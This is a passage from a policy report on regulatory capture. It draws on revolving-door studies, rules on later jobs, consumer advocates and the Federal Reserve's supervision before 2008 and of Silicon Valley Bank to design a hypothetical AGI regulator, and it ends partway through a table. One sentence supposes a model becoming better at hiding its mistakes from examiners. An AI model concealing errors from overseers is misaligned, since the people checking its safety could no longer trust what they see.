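Much of the conflict between these findings disappears when favours to a future employer are separated from general strictness. The patent and credit-rating studies found that people favoured the firms that later hired them, while the banking and agency-head studies measured overall activity and found strictness. Kempf found signs of both in the same profession. The prosecutors are harder to fit into this explanation, because those who left seem to have been more lenient in general.

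Individual discretion probably also matters. A supervisor must review every patent decision, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this approval as mostly a rubber stamp. Prosecutors need approval for many decisions, but they choose which facts to emphasise when they ask for it. The head of a bank regulator can't quietly do favours across a whole agency in the same way.

A favour is also worth more if the firm notices it and nobody else does. The cover sheet of a patent decision names both the examiner and the law firm, so the firm knows who made the decision. Outsiders would have trouble telling a generous decision from a correct one. Public orders against banks create the opposite incentive, because they show an official's toughness to every possible employer.

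The last difference is whether an official's strictness hurts the future employer. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC benefits when the SEC is demanding, because its clients need more help, so it has good reason to hire an SEC lawyer who was tough on them. A patent law firm wants its applications approved, so a strict examiner hurts it directly.

### What changes when the employers are AI developers

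An AGI authority would resemble the patent office on most of these points. Its examiners would have to use judgement, since evidence about an AI model's safety is often ambiguous. A developer that had run its own tests would know when an examiner had overlooked something, but the public would not. An examiner who later joined a developer would be working for a company that her strictness had burdened.

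The small number of developers would add to the pressure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official is about to leave the authority, and each developer independently has a 20% chance of offering her a job that would raise her pay by $1 million a year. If she has offended one developer so badly that it would never hire her, she loses the raise only if that developer would have made an offer and no other does. With n developers, her expected loss is therefore $1 million × 0.2 × 0.8ⁿ⁻¹ a year, which is about $2,900 with 20 developers but $102,000 with four. If all four refused to hire anyone who had been strict with any of them, she would have no chance of a developer job, and her expected loss would be about $590,000 a year.

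The calculation leaves out the jobs that an official who can test advanced AI models could take at a university, an independent evaluator or a technology company that the authority doesn't regulate. The more such jobs there were, the less she would have to fear from developers. Some of these employers might prefer an official with a strict record, and developers might value one too if she could tell them how to pass the authority's tests. The human capital hypothesis would hold at an AGI authority only if enough employers valued a strict record.

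The closest evidence on industries with few employers comes from Brezis and Cariolle, who tracked moves between government and the 20 largest diversified US banks. Officials with the most valuable knowledge and connections were more likely to join the top five. This suggests the largest firms attract the most useful people, but it doesn't suggest those people had been lenient while in government. None of the career studies compared the decisions of officials with few possible employers to those of officials with many.

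The effect of pay gaps is almost as poorly understood. Patent examiners typically earn between $75,000 and $104,000 after two years, and those with a law degree can start at up to $160,000 in a law firm. An experienced federal prosecutor earns at most about $190,000, while partners in top law firms earn from about $550,000 to $1.9 million. The prosecutors had far more to gain, yet the difference in their leniency was 7 percentage points, no larger than the patent examiners'. The jobs and the measures differ too much for this to show that money has no effect. The pay gap between an AGI authority and a frontier developer could be at least as wide as the prosecutors', and no study has isolated the effect of a gap that size.

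Former developer staff might also still own shares in their old company. An official with $5 million in shares would lose $100,000 if her decision cut their value by 2%, whether or not she wanted to work there again. This financial incentive would add to any lingering loyalty, which affected the SEC accountants even without a financial stake. None of the studies measured the effect of shares that officials kept from a former job.

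People's reasons for leaving a developer could have the opposite effect. A researcher who resigned because she thought her employer reckless would probably not go easy on it, and she might care less about a future salary than an ambitious patent examiner would. But she could be too hard on her old employer, or too trusting of a rival she considered more responsible. An authority would also recruit people who left developers on good terms, and they might be comfortable with how their old employers handled risk. No study has separated officials who left an industry in protest from those who left for other reasons, so the Australian finding about former managers may not apply to the protesters.

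An AGI authority would struggle to settle these questions from its own records because it would make too few decisions. Suppose it assigned models to examiners at random, with half going to examiners who later joined a developer, and those examiners approved 73% of models while the others approved 63%, a gap similar to the one at the patent office. By a standard statistical calculation, researchers would need about 680 decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 40 decisions a year, that would take 17 years.

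## Studies of rules meant to limit capture

An AGI authority would need preventive rules from the start, because it could not wait 17 years to learn whether its examiners favoured their future employers. It would have to choose those rules on evidence from other regulators. Researchers have tested publicly funded consumer advocates and limits on officials' later jobs fairly well, but there is much less evidence on higher pay and on rotating staff.

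### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period reduces what an official can gain by doing a favour for a future employer, because the job has to wait and the official's contacts become less useful in the meantime. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the "Revolving Door" in Cabinet Departments*, most federal rules in the United States let former officials take the job immediately but restrict them from lobbying their old colleagues.

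*What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?* (Law and Long, 2012) compares electricity prices between 1960 and 1996 in American states with and without revolving-door laws. The comparison was possible because states adopted these laws at different times. State commissions set electricity prices, so a commission that became less friendly to the utilities should have allowed lower ones. The laws covered state employees in general, so states are unlikely to have passed them because of electricity prices.

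The laws had no detectable effect on average over all the years after adoption. In the year-by-year estimates, prices for industrial customers were 5% to 9% lower for about four years, and then the difference faded. Prices for homes and shops didn't change significantly. The laws may account for only part of the temporary drop in industrial prices, because those prices were already an estimated 3% to 4% lower in the five years before the laws, though that earlier gap wasn't statistically significant.

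Law and Long suggest that the effect faded because utilities had thin margins and eventually had to pass on their rising costs. The utilities may also have found other ways to influence commissioners, such as campaign contributions. Frontier developers could do the same if a ban stopped them from offering jobs to regulators.

Revolving-door laws changed the careers of state utility commissioners, according to Law and Long (2011) in *Revolving Door Laws and State Public Utility Commissioners*. Among 97 commissioners who left office between 1994 and 2005, those whose states barred them from working on their old cases had served 3.2 fewer years, against an average of 6.6, and were 40 percentage points less likely to take a private-sector job. The sample is small. Commissioners in states with such laws also had less expertise. Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues (2026), in *Revolving Door Laws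 and Political Selection*, found a similar drawback in state legislatures, where fewer new candidates entered politics after a law passed. By March 2025, 39 states had such laws, according to a summary for the Cato Institute.

If a ban drove experts away from an AGI authority, that side effect could matter more than the ban's benefit. In McCarty's model, a regulator who knows less defers more to the firm, so the ban might reduce material capture but increase information capture.

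Federal pay records show how much some officials dislike even a mild restriction on their later work. Senior officials may not contact their former agency on anyone else's behalf for a year after leaving. A lawyer who leaves the SEC can't write to it or sit in on a meeting with its staff, though she can advise the people who do. The rule applies only to officials paid above a threshold, which for 2021 was about $185,000 in 2022 dollars. In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) searched payroll data from 2004 to 2021 for people who kept their pay just below the threshold.

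Researchers found suspicious clusters of salaries just below the rule's pay cutoff in 35 of the 151 agencies they tested. They estimated that 31% of staff at those agencies kept their pay below the cutoff, giving up about $11,000 each. Some passed up promotions. At the SEC, the cluster appeared only after the agency lost its exemption from the rule in 2013, so a shortage of senior posts is unlikely to explain it. Some congressional staff also keep their pay below a similar cutoff, and those who do are more likely to become lobbyists, according to PoliSciData, which summarises political science research.

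The agencies with clusters tended to have more autonomy from elected officials. They also imposed 51% fewer paperwork regulations than other agencies, after adjustment for many differences between the agencies. Kalmenovitz and colleagues interpret this as leniency, but an agency may have fewer rules because its job requires fewer.

They then built a model to predict the effect of other policies. It predicted that extending the restriction to two years would cut leniency by only 0.11%, partly because officials could still avoid it by staying below the threshold. An earlier version of the study, summarised in Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023), put the effect of doubling the restrictions at 2%, so the estimate is sensitive to the details. Neither version accounts for a change in the quality of recruits.

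Closer monitoring looked far more effective in the model. Doubling the expected penalty for leniency reduced leniency by 50.3% and the supply of recruits by 3%. However, the halving follows almost directly from the assumed payoffs. If leniency *l* brings the official a benefit of *al* and an expected penalty of ½γ*l*², her best choice is *l* = *a*/γ, so doubling γ halves *l*. The figure is therefore weak evidence about what monitoring would achieve at a real agency.

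Bank supervision has a stricter rule that bans the job itself. Under the Federal Register's *One Year Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (2005), a senior examiner may not take pay from a bank she examined until a year after she leaves her agency. The rule applies if she held the role for at least two of her last twelve months there. Breaking it can bring a fine of up to $250,000 and a ban from the industry for up to five years. The Federal Reserve Board (2016) extended the rule to more of its examiners, raising the number covered from about 100 to about 250, according to Funds Society.

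The Federal Reserve's inspector general later visited four regional Reserve Banks, and none reported a senior examiner taking a restricted job in 2017 or 2018 (Federal Reserve OIG, *The Board Should Finalize Guidance to Clearly Define Those Considered Senior Examiners*, 2020). The rule may have deterred such moves, or few examiners may have wanted to make them. The inspector general checked compliance with the rule but did not assess whether supervision became tougher.

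This rule would probably fail if an AGI authority copied it. It covers only examiners who help lead the supervision of a single banking group, not those who lead work on several unrelated banks. An authority with few experts would probably have them assess every developer's models, so the rule might cover nobody. Barring examiners from jobs at all frontier developers would fix this, but it would also keep them from working for the employers who would pay most for their skills.

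The Federal Reserve has another safeguard that would be easier for an AGI authority to adopt. When an examiner joins a bank she examined in the previous twelve months, her former office must review her working papers for signs that she compromised her findings. An AGI authority could review the work of everyone who left for a developer, and this would not exclude anyone from being hired.

### Higher pay

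A higher salary narrows the gap between what an official earns and what a firm could offer her. It also gives her more to lose if the agency dismisses her for favouring a firm, but this deters her only if someone might catch her. A flat raise achieves nothing without that risk, as in Laffont and Tirole's model.

The direct evidence is limited. Among Law and Long's 97 commissioners, those who earned more relative to average income in their state did not stay significantly longer. Most of the commissioners earned between about 2.5 and 3.7 times the average, so the comparison doesn't show what a much larger raise would do. It also doesn't show whether the better-paid commissioners were stricter.

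Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AGI authority has 100 technical staff and adds $1 million a year to each salary to match the developers. That would cost $100 million a year, which a large government could afford, but each of them would earn more than twice as much as the US president. A legislature might refuse for that reason alone. Still, unlike a ban, higher pay should enlarge the pool of applicants. An authority that wanted a long cooling-off period could pay recruits more to accept it.

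### Rotating examiners

Rotation breaks up the long relationships that secret favours depend on in Martimort's model. Ayres and Braithwaite (1991), in *Tripartism*, argue that it also has a drawback, because the conditions that let a regulator and a firm learn to cooperate often also let them collude. A developer's staff might volunteer a worrying test result to an examiner they trusted to respond sensibly, but they would have less reason to trust a stranger who would leave within a year.

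*The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2013), a study of American electricity regulation from 1980 to 2007, provides some indirect evidence on the value of experience. Utilities start most reviews of their own prices, usually to ask for an increase. In a typical year a utility had a 28% chance of a review, but the chance was about six percentage points lower where commissioners had served 2.8 years longer on average. Fremeth and colleagues think experienced commissioners monitored the utilities more effectively. These commissioners had spent longer in the job but not necessarily longer with one company, so the result is only weak evidence of what would be lost through rotation.

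If examiners rotated yearly among four developers, an examiner would return to the first developer in the fifth year, by which time its models and staff might have changed completely. An authority could limit the loss of knowledge by replacing half of each team at a time, so that someone always knew the developer's systems.

### Public advocates and tripartism

Ayres and Braithwaite's own remedy, which they call tripartism, is to give a public interest group a role in regulation. The group would see the regulator's information, take part in its negotiations with the firm and be able to go to court if the regulator failed to act. The regulator and the firm could still cooperate, but a firm that wanted an improper favour would have to win over the group as well.

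Their case was theoretical. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* objects that interest groups exert influence in subtler and more varied ways than the scheme allows for, so giving them legal powers is unlikely to serve the general welfare. The scheme also needs capable groups, and Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive regulation and developing economics*, acknowledges that most developing countries have fewer organisations able to play this part. A rich country might have the same difficulty with AI, because few groups outside the developers could interpret a test of an unreleased model.

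American utility regulation offers a partial test of tripartism. By 2003, 33 states had created public advocates to argue for electricity customers. These are government offices rather than private groups, but they have much of what tripartism calls for: they receive the utilities' filings, give evidence at hearings and can appeal decisions. In 2009, the average office had 10 to 15 staff and a budget of $1 million to $2 million. Funding may come from the state budget or a fee on utility bills (City Energy Project, 2022).

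A case from Illinois shows how an advocate can change a decision. In 2006 the utility Commonwealth Edison asked to earn an 11% return on its shareholders' investment. The Citizens Utility Board, a consumer advocate, hired an expert who used a different method and argued for a much lower return. The commission allowed 10.045%, less than the 10.19% its own staff had recommended. Commissioners must base their decisions on the evidence before them, and a court may overturn decisions that aren't, so they couldn't simply ignore the expert.

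Fremeth and colleagues looked for the same effect across 1,349 price reviews. Commissions in states with advocates allowed returns that were 0.45 percentage points lower, which would cost the average utility $7.9 million a year, or 3.7% of its operating income. Utilities in those states were also 14 percentage points less likely to have a review in a given year, probably because they expected a worse result and put off asking for one.

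The lower return saved a household only about $6 a year. Households saved another $42 because advocates shifted costs onto businesses, though that estimate depends on only three states. The main result is also less secure than a reader might expect from the number of reviews. The analysis compares each state with itself over time, so it depends on the 16 states that created advocates after 1980. Seven of those did so in 1981 and have only one earlier year for comparison.

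Whether a state created an advocate also depended on its politics. Holburn and Vanden Bergh (2006) examined the 31 states that created one between 1970 and 1995 in *Consumer capture of regulatory institutions*. A Democratic government with the weakest prospects of re-election had about a 20% chance of creating an advocate in a given year, compared with less than 1% for one that looked secure. Holburn and Vanden Bergh infer that politicians used advocates to protect their policies from their successors. This seems to have worked, since Fremeth and colleagues knew of no state that had abolished its advocate.

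An advocate before an AGI authority would first need to know whom it represented. Electricity customers all want lower bills, although they disagree about who should pay. Many AI users want new models quickly, while people who never use them may bear some of the risk. An office that represented users might side with the developer, so the law would have to require it to argue for public safety.

An AI advocate would also need 10 to 15 people who could challenge a developer's tests, and they could be hard to find. But an advocate can do useful work without matching the developer's knowledge. The Illinois expert didn't run a power company but still questioned the method behind a number. An AI advocate could similarly ask why a developer had tested a model for two days instead of two weeks, provided the law let it see the confidential results.

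### Hiring from a small pool

An authority that restricts the jobs officials can take after they leave must still decide how to treat their previous jobs. The simplest option is to reject anyone who recently worked for a developer or owns shares in one. Alternatively, the authority could hire such people but require them to sell their shares (divestment) and take no part in decisions about their old employer (recusal).

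Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2,000 people in a country can competently test the most capable AI models, and the authority needs 50 of them. Of these people, 1,500 have worked for a frontier developer in the past two years, and another 200 left earlier but still own shares. A ban on both groups would exclude 85% of the pool and leave 300 people. If one in 20 of those left would accept a government job, the authority could hire 15.

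Suppose the authority instead required divestment and recusal, and this halved the acceptance rate among the 1,700 people affected, to one in 40. It could then hire about 42 of them, plus the 15 others. If the 42 came equally from four developers, about 11 would have to recuse themselves whenever one of those developers sought approval.

| Hiring rule (invented numbers) | People eligible | Likely recruits | Free to judge each developer's models |
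|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 2,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Ban on recent developer staff and shareholders | 300 | 15 | 15 |
| Divestment with recusal | 2,000 | 57 | 46 |

The result depends on where the recruits come from. If 30 of the 42 had worked for the same developer, only 27 people could judge that developer's models. The result depends just as much on the acceptance rates, which are guesses.

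Recusal also works less well in an industry with few firms. An examiner who owned shares in one developer could profit by delaying a rival's model, even if she never handled her old employer's. Divestment would therefore have to cover every frontier developer. A collection of state rules from the Missouri Public Service Commission includes a precedent from utility regulation, in which one state requires commissioners who involuntarily acquire utility shares to sell them within a reasonable time or lose their office.

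US federal law also requires officials to recuse themselves while they negotiate for a job, as Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors* explains. That would not prevent favouritism before the negotiations begin. The patent examiners in Tabakovic and Wollmann's study favoured even nearby firms that never hired them, so an AGI examiner might start pleasing developers long before any of them made an offer.

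The options also differ in how soon they would provide staff. Under a two-year ban, a person who left a developer today could not join the regulator for two years. Divestment could take days for shares that trade on a stock exchange, but shares in a private company might take months or longer to sell because the owner may need the company's permission. Training new experts would be slowest. A doctorate takes about five years, and a graduate who already understood machine learning might need another year or two of practice on advanced models, though that is a rough guess.

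An authority that had to open within a year would therefore have little choice but to hire from developers, with divestment and recusal as conditions. It could train other recruits in the meantime and tighten its hiring rules as they became competent. In the invented example, 40 trainees and the 15 outsiders could run the authority without anyone from a developer. But if the trainees left as quickly as the more recent bank officials in Lucca and colleagues' data, only about 26 would remain after three years. Even if all the outsiders stayed, the authority would have about 41 people and again be short of staff, unless it trained new examiners as fast as the old ones left.

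## Federal Reserve bank supervision before the 2008 crisis

Before the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had expert staff, a secure income and unusually strong legal protection. It still failed to restrain the mortgage lending that led to the crisis. An AGI authority could have the same advantages and fail in the same way, so it matters whether the Fed was captured or failed for other reasons.

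### How the Fed supervised large banks

The Fed supervised bank holding companies, which own banks, and state-chartered banks that had joined the Federal Reserve System, according to *Role of Federal Reserve in Bank Supervision and Regulation* (2010), a staff report for the official inquiry into the crisis. Its Board of Governors in Washington set policy, while twelve regional Reserve Banks did most of the examining. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, or New York Fed, oversaw several of the largest banking groups.

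Resident examiners worked inside large banks all year. The New York Fed called them relationship managers, and they often brought in specialists for a closer look at a subject, according to the investigative news organisation ProPublica. Supervisors graded each bank from 1 (strongest) to 5 (weakest) and kept the grades secret, because news of a bad one might frighten customers into withdrawing their money. The secrecy also prevented outsiders from noticing if a grade was too generous.

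Each Reserve Bank has nine directors. The member banks in its region elect six, three of whom represent the banks, and the Board of Governors appoints the other three. All nine helped choose the Reserve Bank's president until 2010, when the Dodd-Frank Act excluded the three who represent the banks. At a hearing recorded in the Senate Banking Committee's *Improving Financial Institution Supervision* (2015), William Dudley, then president of the New York Fed, denied that the people he regulated had appointed him. Senator Jack Reed replied that the banks still elected some of the directors who had appointed him.

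Elected officials had less influence over the Fed. Governors serve fourteen-year terms, and the president can remove them only for cause, a protection that survived the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling. The Fed pays its expenses mainly from interest on its investments, so it doesn't need Congress to approve a budget each year. The president nominates the governors and the Senate confirms them, but neither chooses the head of the New York Fed, so in this respect the New York Fed was better insulated from elected officials than from banks.

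### The unused power over mortgages

The Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act of 1994 let the Fed write rules against abusive mortgage lending, including by lenders it didn't otherwise supervise. Over the next eleven years, the market for subprime mortgages (loans to people with weak credit) grew from $35 billion to $665 billion, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Officials inside the Fed knew about the danger. One governor, Edward Gramlich, gave a speech on predatory lending in March 2001, which the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission cites in its report on the crisis.

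The FCIC found that the Fed fined Citigroup for lending violations but made only minimal changes to its own rules. According to HousingWire's *Commission finds financial crisis was avoidable*, the commission called the Fed's failure to set prudent mortgage standards "pivotal" because only the Fed had the power to set them. Kwak adds that the Fed declined to examine nonbank mortgage lenders for breaches of consumer protection law. He thinks this contradicted the intent of the 1994 act, which covered certain types of loan regardless of what kind of company made them.

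This inaction helped lenders and harmed the public, but Carpenter and Moss's test for capture also requires evidence that the industry deliberately caused the inaction.

### What the Beim report found

In 2009 Dudley asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University and former investment banker, to investigate why the New York Fed had missed the crisis. Beim worked with eight senior New York Fed officials and interviewed dozens of employees. He could ask anyone anything, on the understanding that his 27-page report would stay secret. The FCIC published the report in 2011 among hundreds of other documents.

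The report found that supervisors had deferred too much to banks, which made them less aggressive in finding problems and following up on them. Employees were also afraid to contradict their bosses. Managers wanted consensus, and successive reviews weakened what examiners had written. Some specialists complained that relationship managers controlled access to "their" banks. One supervisor said he had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Senior officers asked Beim to delete that remark, and he refused.

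The promise of secrecy probably made these interviews franker than public testimony would have been. However, the employees were looking back on a disaster, and some may have preferred to blame their bosses or the culture for their own mistakes. Beim also had no similar study of a successful regulator for comparison. His report is therefore good evidence that deference was common, but weaker evidence that it caused the Fed to miss the crisis.

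Repeated review can weaken findings even if nobody favours the bank. In a hypothetical case, five managers review each criticism, and each has a 20% chance of softening it because the evidence seems incomplete. Only about 33% of criticisms (0.8⁵) would get through unchanged. If managers rarely made findings harsher, their caution would help the bank as much as favouritism would.

In *Testimony of David O. Beim* (2014), Beim said he had found no evidence that the New York Fed put banks' interests ahead of the public's, but had found a great deal of timidity. He attributed officials' deference less to culture than to their wish to get along with their colleagues, their hopes of a job at a bank, and the gap between what banks and regulators knew.

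Beim's example of the gap in knowledge between regulators and bankers came from his own career. In 1979 he began building a business in swaps, contracts in which two parties exchange streams of payments. About a year later, New York Fed officials asked his bank to explain them. He spent several hours doing so, but the officials' understanding was still elementary compared with that of bankers who worked on swaps full time. Beim said that regulators could demand any figures they wanted but needed bankers to explain the strategy behind the figures, and that bankers explain less to officials who confront them. An examiner might therefore be polite to a bank because she needs its help, even if she doesn't admire it or want to work there.

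### Kwak's account of cultural capture

Kwak's three sources of cultural capture, which are shared identity, status and relationships, explain some of the Fed's conduct better than the rest.

Shared identity affects trust outside the laboratory too. In one experiment, trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than others, even though the army had assigned the platoons at random. Before the crisis, no federal bank regulator had consumer protection as its main job, so few people joined one to protect borrowers. Kwak expects that an official who saw herself as a steward of efficient markets would have been more willing to believe that lighter rules made credit cheaper. This could help explain why the Fed used its mortgage powers so little. A more direct example is the resident supervisor who told a bank executive "I'm one of you", though Kwak doesn't say which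 agency employed that person.

People can defer to high status even when it is irrelevant to the question. In another experiment, researchers held a trivia quiz and then called some participants "stars", choosing them effectively at random. Other players then offered the stars more money. Bankers had wealth, glamour and the support of famous economists. At the 2014 hearing, Senator Sherrod Brown quoted a Fed supervisor who had found it "very hard to challenge" a bank that was earning $4 billion to $5 billion a quarter. This is unusually direct evidence that success discouraged scrutiny, but the supervisor could also have taken the high profits as a sign that the bank was sound.

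Status explains another of Kwak's examples less well. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan told the Fed's main policy conference that financial liberalisation was making the system less stable. Donald Kohn of the Fed and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, criticised him strongly, and the Fed didn't change its policy. Rajan was one of the world's leading scholars of finance, so his critics can't have dismissed him for lack of prestige, but his message did conflict with what they already believed.

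People are reluctant to disappoint someone they will see again. A study found that supermarket cashiers' speed depended on how productive the colleagues behind them were, but only if they often shared shifts. Beim also thought that examiners deferred partly because they wanted to stay on good terms with people they met every day. In a more serious case, the press reported just before the 2014 hearing that a New York Fed employee had passed confidential information to a former colleague at Goldman Sachs.

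Daily contact doesn't explain the Fed's failure on mortgages, however, because the governors in Washington were responsible for the mortgage rules and the Fed had chosen not to send examiners to check nonbank lenders.

### Whether habits changed after the crisis

The New York Fed reorganised its supervision in 2011, assigning a team of 12 to 40 people to each of the largest firms and stationing more specialists inside them. Dudley testified that examiners had to move to another institution after three to five years, and that their annual reviews now took account of whether they spoke up. A committee from across the Fed made the most important supervisory decisions, and only three of its sixteen members were from New York.

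Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience helping banks follow rules, joined the New York Fed as one of the new specialists in October 2011. It placed her at Goldman Sachs, which had come under the Fed's supervision during the crisis, and fired her seven months later. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations, which she shared with ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life*.

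Some of the recordings concern a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander in January 2012. European regulators wanted banks to hold more capital to cover possible losses. Santander reduced the capital it needed by transferring shares in its Brazilian business to Goldman, which would return them after a few years. Michael Silva, who led the New York Fed's team at Goldman and had worked on the Beim report, called the deal "legal but shady" and put Goldman's fee at $40 million.

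Silva told his team he wanted to make Goldman nervous, but he told Segarra that the New York Fed's general counsel had restrained him. After the team questioned Goldman, one examiner worried that pushing too hard might discourage the bank from disclosing such deals in future. Goldman had brought this deal to the Fed's attention itself, although the law already required it to answer the Fed's questions. The examiner's worry supports Beim's point that regulators are polite because they want banks to volunteer information. The general counsel's objection is weaker evidence of deference, since it concerned the limits of the Fed's legal powers. Dudley testified that his staff had checked with Spain's central bank and concluded that the deal didn't threaten Goldman's safety.

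Segarra's main dispute with her superiors was about Goldman's rules on conflicts of interest. She concluded that the bank had no company-wide policy that met the Fed's guidance. She and another examiner who was present said that specialists stationed at other banks agreed that Goldman's policies fell short. But a colleague on the Goldman team then found a section on the subject in the bank's code of conduct. In a 40-minute meeting, Silva repeatedly pressed her to say that Goldman had a policy that needed improvement. She said her superiors could overrule her once she had submitted her findings, but she wouldn't change them herself. Silva fired her a week later, saying that the New York Fed no longer trusted her not to put her own judgement above everyone else's.

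The New York Fed publicly rejected the allegations about its supervision (New York Fed, 2014). It said it had dismissed Segarra purely for her performance, that she had never worked as an examiner before, and that senior colleagues had taken her concerns seriously. Goldman said it had long had a comprehensive approach to conflicts of interest. A judge dismissed Segarra's lawsuit because the facts didn't fit the law she had sued under, without deciding who was right. Two compliance experts told ProPublica that Goldman's code didn't amount to the policy the Fed's guidance required.

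Some colleagues found Segarra abrasive, and she interrupts people in the recordings. Dudley objected that the public had heard only about ten minutes of the 46 hours. The episode can't show how the New York Fed normally treated its examiners. But Segarra's manager had advised her to sound less conclusive, and to say "definitely" only when others agreed. The Beim report had criticised this habit of softening findings to reach consensus, and had recommended hiring independent thinkers even if some proved disruptive.

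Federal Reserve OIG (2016), a later and broader report from the Fed's own inspector general, found that supervision employees at the Reserve Banks still held back their views. The reasons included fear of retaliation in performance reviews, a belief that nobody would act on what they said, and a feeling that they had to be completely sure before speaking. So the reforms had not removed the problem, though the findings don't show whether it had shrunk since 2009. The issue came up again when Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023.

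### Other explanations for the Fed's failure

Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, recalled that the hard part of developing his theory of cultural capture was distinguishing it from ideology. Presidents from Ronald Reagan onwards had appointed officials who already favoured deregulation, and popular versions of academic finance supported their views. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Fed from 1987 to 2006, had argued for free markets long before he took the job, so his doubts about strict mortgage rules needn't have come from friendships with bankers. Insulating the Fed couldn't keep such beliefs out, because elected presidents chose its governors, and the governors' long terms could help the beliefs last.

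Legal limits also weakened the Fed's supervision somewhat. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 required the Fed to rely as far as possible on other agencies to examine the securities and insurance businesses inside banking groups. This made it harder for the Fed to see a whole group's risks, but the Act did not remove the Fed's power to write mortgage rules.

Some agencies may have been lax because they were competing for banks. A lender could change its regulator by changing its charter, or operating licence, and McCoy (2009) testified that shopping for the laxest regime helped dangerous loans spread. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which regulated savings banks and was funded by their fees, let the lender IndyMac backdate new capital to look healthier. Kwak thinks the agency was perhaps the worst offender. But competition can't explain the Fed's inaction on mortgages, because the Fed's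 mortgage rules would have applied whichever regulator a lender chose.

Plain error is a stronger rival explanation to capture. According to the FCIC, the Fed and other regulators increasingly recognised the trouble in housing but expected the damage to be contained. Beim pointed out that hardly anyone foresaw the collapse. Many banks had kept large amounts of the risky securities and lost heavily, which suggests that they believed their own reassurances. Kwak asks why regulators' mistakes so often favoured the industry, but that pattern doesn't prove capture, since almost any optimistic mistake during a lending boom favours lenders.

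Ideology and error together probably explain more of the mortgage failure than friendship with bankers does. Cultural capture is a more convincing explanation of why examiners inside the banks deferred to bankers, although hopes of a job in banking and dependence on bankers' explanations would have had similar effects. Kwak claims only that cultural capture probably contributed to deregulation, not that it was the main cause.

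Better evidence could separate these explanations, because each predicts a different pattern.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Cultural capture | Examiners become more lenient the longer they stay at one bank, even if they never want a bank job |
| Free-market belief | Officials held the same views before they joined, and those who rarely meet bankers are just as lenient |
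| Legal limits | Supervision is weak only where the law restricts it |
| Competition for charters | Agencies are most lenient with banks that can easily change regulators |
| Plain error | Officials are wrong just as often when the industry has nothing to gain from the mistake |

Kwak doubts that experiments are practical in regulatory policy, but a regulator could run one on a smaller question, whether contact with a bank makes examiners more lenient. It could randomly assign examiners to work at a bank or at headquarters, then after a year ask both groups to grade the same set of anonymous files. If the examiners at the bank graded more leniently, contact would be the likely cause. Someone would still have to judge which group was right, because the examiners at the bank might have learned that some apparent problems were harmless.

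### Examiners inside an AI company

Kwak associates cultural capture with technically complex issues, an industry with high status and an attractive social purpose, and regulators who resemble the industry's staff and know them socially. Most of these conditions would also be present at a frontier developer. A developer that promised to cure diseases could appeal to an examiner's ideals as well as her ambition. Kwak also expects cultural influence to matter more where bribes and similar rewards are difficult, so strict rules on gifts and later jobs would not be enough.

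Rapid hiring could increase the risk of capture. In 2009 the New York Fed was expanding its supervision staff by about 18%, and many recruits came from industry. The *FRB New York Operations Review Internal Team Scope Memorandum* (2009) warned that recruits from industry could take time to develop a supervisor's perspective. The New York Fed had experienced supervisors to train them, but a new AGI regulator would have very few.

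Examiners would also depend on the developer to interpret what they saw, as the Fed's officials did with swaps. For example, they might need its researchers to explain why a model had suddenly become better at hiding its mistakes. AGI examiners would have less to guide them than bank examiners, who can check capital against numerical standards and draw on a long history of bank failures. Comparing companies would also be harder with only a few of them.

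But an AGI authority would have some advantages over the Fed. It could have a second team repeat the tests on the same model without meeting the developer's staff, whereas nobody can rerun a bank's year of trading. It could publish more of its findings, after removing trade secrets and dangerous details, because an AI developer has no depositors who might start a bank run. It could also make public safety its main purpose from the start. Kwak suggests that the Environmental Protection Agency resists industry partly because it attracts people who want to protect the environment.

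The authority would also have to decide who could overrule a resident examiner. Dudley argued that central committees guard against capture because no single person or Reserve Bank makes the final decision. Beim wanted to give lower-level officials more responsibility and thought moving power to Washington was a mistake. Central review would help if the resident had become too friendly with the developer, but in Segarra's case the resident was the stricter party. The authority could keep every examiner's original findings on file and require anyone who changed one to sign a written explanation. Auditors could then check whether the changes usually favoured the developer.

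## Federal Reserve supervision of Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, and officials later estimated that the failure cost the federal deposit insurance fund $16.1 billion. The Fed's staff had documented several of the bank's most serious weaknesses more than a year earlier. Officials at an AGI authority might likewise find a problem and still not act on it, and hiring better experts alone wouldn't remove that danger.

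### How the bank failed

The bank served technology start-ups and the funds that invest in them. As investors put more money into start-ups, the start-ups deposited it at the bank, whose assets grew from about $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021. By the end of 2022, about 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so most of its large customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

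The bank put much of this money into long-term bonds while interest rates were low. Such bonds lose value when rates rise. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year is worth about 80 cents on the dollar once new bonds pay 4%. Accounting rules let a bank leave such a loss out of its capital if it intends to hold the bond to maturity. According to the Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), the bank's losses on these bonds had reached about $15.2 billion by the end of 2022, when its capital was $15.5 billion.

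On 8 March 2023 the bank's parent company announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2 billion from investors. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked for another $100 billion the day after. California's bank regulator then closed the bank.

### What supervisors knew and when

The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco examined the bank jointly with the California regulator, under the oversight of the Board of Governors. The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review and the inspector general's report give much the same chronology.

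| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Growth was outpacing the bank's risk controls | Rated the bank satisfactory overall and its liquidity (ability to pay out cash) strong |
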